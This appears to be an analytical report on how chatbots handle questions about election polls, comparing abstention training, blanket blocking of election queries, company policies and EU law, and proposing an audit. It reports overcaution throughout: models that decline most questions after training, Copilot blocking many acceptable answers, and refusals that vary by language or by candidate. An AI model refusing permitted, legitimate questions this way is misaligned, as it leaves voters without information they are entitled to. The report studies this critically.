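Training with the three-way reward cut false answers by about 44 per 100 questions and correct answers by about 4. For someone asking about polls, the drop in false answers is worth the loss of correct ones. The result was worse for a small Qwen model, which declined 83 percent of the questions after training, up from 32.5 percent, while its correct answers fell from 23 to 11.9 percent.

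Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of answers contain only false answers and admissions of uncertainty, so admitting uncertainty almost always scores highest. The model may soon decline every question. If it does, all its answers get the same score and it stops learning.

KARL avoids this problem by rewarding "I don't know" only if none of the model's answers to that question is correct. If at least one is correct, declining scores the same as a false answer. Training also begins with a stage that rewards only correct answers on many questions, so the model learns what it can answer before it learns to decline.

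Developers would need to change that rule for polls, because a lucky guess can look like knowledge. If there are 20 believable percentages and the model guesses eight times at random, it has about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of being right at least once. KARL would then penalize the model for declining a question about a poll it had never seen. Developers know that a model without search can't have the answer for polls published after its training text ends, so they could mark every question about those polls as one to decline.

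How much accuracy a model loses also seems to depend on details of the training. Wei and colleagues reported almost no loss of correct answers for the same Llama model on Natural Questions, but a smaller drop in false answers, from 49.2 to 30.9 percent. Even before training, the model scored differently in the two papers, so their set-ups were not identical. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the reward for declining to answer, and that moderate rewards worked particularly well for larger models. In *TIAR* (2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues varied that reward during training and reported no loss of accuracy, though their method beat the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 question sets.

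A model that declines more questions can still be wrong most of the time when it answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports results for a Qwen3 model trained with rewards that depended on checking its answers against retrieved text. After training, the model declined 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent, so about six in ten of those answers were still incorrect.

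None of these experiments used election polls. Most of their questions have fixed answers, but the right answer to a question about polls can change overnight. A model that has learned to decline such questions may keep declining even after its search has found a relevant poll. Normally, only a model's developer can do this kind of training at scale, and the training may also change how the model answers questions on other subjects.

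### Blocking in 2024

Blocking usually relies on separate software that recognises an election question and replaces the answer with a fixed message. Google announced such restrictions for Gemini in the United States in December 2023 and had applied them in India by March 2024. Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* quotes the company as saying it acted "out of an abundance of caution". When people asked about the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and pointed them to Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Google then extended the restrictions to other AI products, including the summaries in its search results.

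AlgorithmWatch tested how well these measures worked before three German state elections in September 2024. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes the early results, based on 107,021 answers to 512 questions. By the end of September, the researchers had collected 598,717 answers to 817 questions from Copilot, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They told the companies what they had found before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony, then watched for changes before the Brandenburg election three weeks later.

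Only Microsoft's answers changed. Copilot now blocked about 80 percent of the questions, up from about 35 percent in August. Manual checks suggested that only 5 to 10 percent of the answers it did give contained a clear factual error, and 93 percent included links.

The improvement was much weaker for some subjects. AlgorithmWatch found that Copilot blocked about 80 percent of questions about how the elections worked, but sometimes only 2 percent of those about parties or candidates. A question about polls usually names a party or a candidate, so Copilot might well have failed to block it.

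Blocking also prevents many good answers. If the blocked questions would have produced clear errors at the same 5% to 10% rate as the others, Copilot withheld 9 to 19 acceptable answers for each bad one. The real ratio could be lower, because Microsoft may have blocked the harder questions.

Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in the browser, but its developer interface had no such protection. Through that interface, 45 percent of its answers were inaccurate before the Thuringia and Saxony elections and 60 percent before Brandenburg's. The error rate was about 30 percent for GPT-3.5 and 14 percent for GPT-4o. These rates cover election questions in general. Google told AlgorithmWatch that ordinary users would not see Gemini's answers from the developer interface. That is true for Google's own app, but other companies build products on the interface, and their users may see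 them.

### Uneven refusals

Whether a chatbot blocks a question can depend on the language. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 European and US elections in ten languages, twice each. Copilot blocked 93 percent of the questions about the European elections in English but 23 percent in Greek. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96 percent in English to 20 percent in German. In a smaller test, Gemini answered 2 percent of election questions, while ChatGPT blocked hardly any.

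Copilot's blocking rate also depended on wording, falling from 91 to about 72 percent across five languages when the researchers replaced terms such as "US election" with "EU election" in otherwise matching questions. In Dutch it fell from 74 to 39 percent, leaving Dutch voters less protected from errors about their own election than about an American one.

Three months after the original tests, Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the questions about the European elections. Copilot's blocking rate had dropped from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. The rates had become more equal across languages, but mainly because Copilot now blocked much less often in all of them. They came across the change by chance and found little explanation from Microsoft.

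Newer models also refuse inconsistently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98 percent of the short questions in German but only 13 percent when the question included full background, and it refused 54 percent in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when the questions were longer, especially in French. Declining to vote is easier to defend than declining to report a poll, but the experiment shows how easily a change of wording or language can get around a refusal.

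### Whether refusing protects voters

Stanusch and colleagues argue that if companies have no other effective safeguard, strict and consistent blocking is better than ChatGPT's approach of answering almost everything, because a chatbot can produce false statements that nobody has checked. Thorsten Thiel, a political scientist whom Marsh quotes, also considered blocking and better links right in principle but found the companies' efforts insufficient. AlgorithmWatch wants chatbots to send people to reliable information by human authors instead of summarising it.

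OpenAI and Anthropic now treat refusals as a fault when they test their models for political bias. Bernard is somewhat sceptical of this in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), because it isn't obvious that declining to discuss a subject is a form of bias. Refusing to report polls is unhelpful, but it treats the parties unequally only if the chatbot refuses for some and not others. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the refusals in their study of the 2024 US election were deliberate safeguards against misleading predictions, yet one model refused to give percentages for Kamala Harris while giving them for Donald Trump.

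Poll results are public, and people who want to vote tactically have a good reason to ask for them. Blocking a chatbot from answering protects these voters only if the source they turn to next is better. A well-kept list of polls that the chatbot links to probably is better, but simply suggesting a web search may lead them to a fake poll. When Google AI switched to lists of links in early 2026, States United found that it did not consistently recommend official state websites. Opinion polls usually have no official website.

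The case for blocking election questions was reasonable in 2023, when Bing Chat got the latest Bavarian polls right in only three of 12 answers. It is weaker for a current chatbot that can search the web and get most polls right. "I have no poll for this race" is a much better refusal than "I can't discuss elections" because it answers the question, and it is the correct answer when nobody has polled the race.

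### What the companies say they do

The largest AI companies have named trusted sources for voting rules, and some have named one for vote counts. None of their 2026 election statements names a source for opinion polls.

| Company | Voting rules | Vote counts | Opinion polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works | Associated Press | Web search, no named source |
| Anthropic | Banner linking to TurboVote, from Democracy Works | Web search | Web search, no named source |
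| Google | State and local governments, Democracy Works | Associated Press | No named source |

OpenAI had its vote counts running by October 2026. For other election questions, it promises to keep improving how web search finds useful information and shows links. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) describes similar data in Google's AI search products and in Gemini. Google has partly reversed its 2024 policy. Bernard found in June 2026 that Gemini and Google's AI Mode responded to election questions again, while the ordinary search page still left out AI answers.

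Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) comes closest to a measurement relevant to polls. The company asked its models more than 600 questions about the US midterms and counted how often they searched the web. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92 percent of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 on 95 percent. If the rates are the same for questions about polls, the models would answer 5 to 8 percent of them without searching, which is when invented figures are most likely. The topics included "polling", though this could mean polling places. The test did not show whether the models found the right page or copied the right number.

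Other companies have said less. According to Bernard, Microsoft had not updated its election commitments for 2026, Meta's statement did not cover safeguards for Meta AI, Perplexity's 2024 election hub was inactive, and xAI, the developer of Grok, had no clear election policy. A Brazilian review in July 2026, signed by 66 organisations, also found no identifiable election policy for Grok or Meta's Llama. ChatGPT and Claude had one, but Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* (2026) reports gaps in what the companies disclosed about audits and how well their safeguards work.

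### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Operators must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The law does not require a poll database or set a maximum rate of false polling figures.

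Bing has been on the Digital Services Act list since April 2023, and Stanusch and colleagues conclude that the act's rules cover Copilot because it was part of Bing. It was less clear whether they covered Gemini, which has its own web address. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

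ChatGPT is on the list as a search engine because its search feature has about 159 million users in the EU. The legal status of answers it writes without searching is less clear. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If that argument fails, the law may bind OpenAI least on answers written without a search, which are the most likely to contain invented polling numbers.

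The European Commission's election guidelines, which are recommendations, are more specific. They list election polls among the things people could fake with AI and say that "hallucinations" can mislead voters. They advise companies to base AI answers on reliable sources, check that references match the pages they cite, and measure the accuracy of answers about elections. A number check and a regular audit of polling figures would fit this advice well. The advice on sources applies less well to polls, because its example is official information from electoral authorities, which generally do not run opinion polls.

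The guidelines don't settle the argument about blocking, because they recommend that companies both prevent false content and respect freedom of information. They also recommend testing whether a safeguard works and whether it has unintended effects, for example by comparing two versions of a product.

Researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI too, and that data could show how many people ask about polls. AlgorithmWatch's experience with Microsoft suggests this won't be easy. Microsoft's data showed a few thousand Copilot queries that were probably about the elections over the four days around each vote, but AlgorithmWatch had little chance to request more data after seeing the first batch.

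### A before-and-after test

Anthropic's test of election misuse pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused every request would fail half the test. A test for invented polls can likewise pair races that have polls with races that have none.

In this example, whose numbers are all made up, an auditor asks 300 questions about races with published polls and 100 about races that nobody has polled. The auditor tests three versions of the same chatbot: the old one, one with a poll database and training to abstain, and one that blocks most election questions. An answer with any invented figure goes in the "invented" row, even if its other numbers are right. An answer counts as a needless refusal if it evades a question that the published polls could answer.

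| | Before | Database and training | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Races with polls (300)** | | | |
| Correct | 210 | 255 | 15 |
| Invented figure | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| Other wrong figure | 39 | 12 | 2 |
| Needless refusal | 15 | 27 | 282 |
| **Races without polls (100)** | | | |
| No figure, as it should be | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Invented figure | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| Other wrong figure | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The old version invented figures in 80 of its 400 answers, the database version in 14 and the blocking version in 2. But the blocking version correctly answered only 15 of the 300 questions about races with polls. The database version gave 45 more correct answers than the old one, but it also needlessly refused 12 more questions. The developers should look into those refusals.

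Gao and colleagues combine the three outcomes in one score. If T is the share of correct answers, U the share of refusals and F the share of false answers, then

score = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T.

For the races with polls, this gives about 0.75 for the old version, 0.93 for the one with a database and 0.11 for the one that blocks. The formula is convenient, but it hides how bad a false figure is compared with a missing one. An auditor can make that choice openly by subtracting L points for each answer with a wrong figure:

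score = right answers − L × wrong answers.

If proper refusals for races without polls count as right, the database version has 345 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and the blocking version has 114 and 4. Blocking is better only if 114 − 4L is greater than 345 − 28L, where L is the harm of one wrong answer relative to the benefit of one right answer. That means L must be above 9.6. This comparison overstates the value of blocking, because a fixed message about elections does not tell anyone that a race has no polls.

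The auditor should run the old and new versions side by side, with the same questions on the same days. Gemini's error rate in AlgorithmWatch's tests rose by 15 points in the three weeks between one set of elections and the next, although the researchers saw no response from Google to their findings. If Google had introduced a useful fix during that time, a before-and-after comparison might have made it look harmful.

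Asking both versions the same questions also makes the result easier to judge, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose 70 questions drew an invented figure from the old version alone and 4 from the database version alone. If the two versions were equally good, those 74 questions should split roughly in half, so chance can't plausibly explain a split of 70 to 4. A split of 8 to 2 in a small test would be much less convincing, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

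Some of the test questions should be new to the developers, because Microsoft had already seen the question about Bavarian polls before the 2023 retest. To test for false-source figures, the auditor can add a fake poll to a private copy of the database, mark the poll as withdrawn, and measure how long the chatbot keeps quoting it. Copilot's blocking rate in English fell by two thirds in three months, so a company that passes in the spring should repeat the test before an autumn election.
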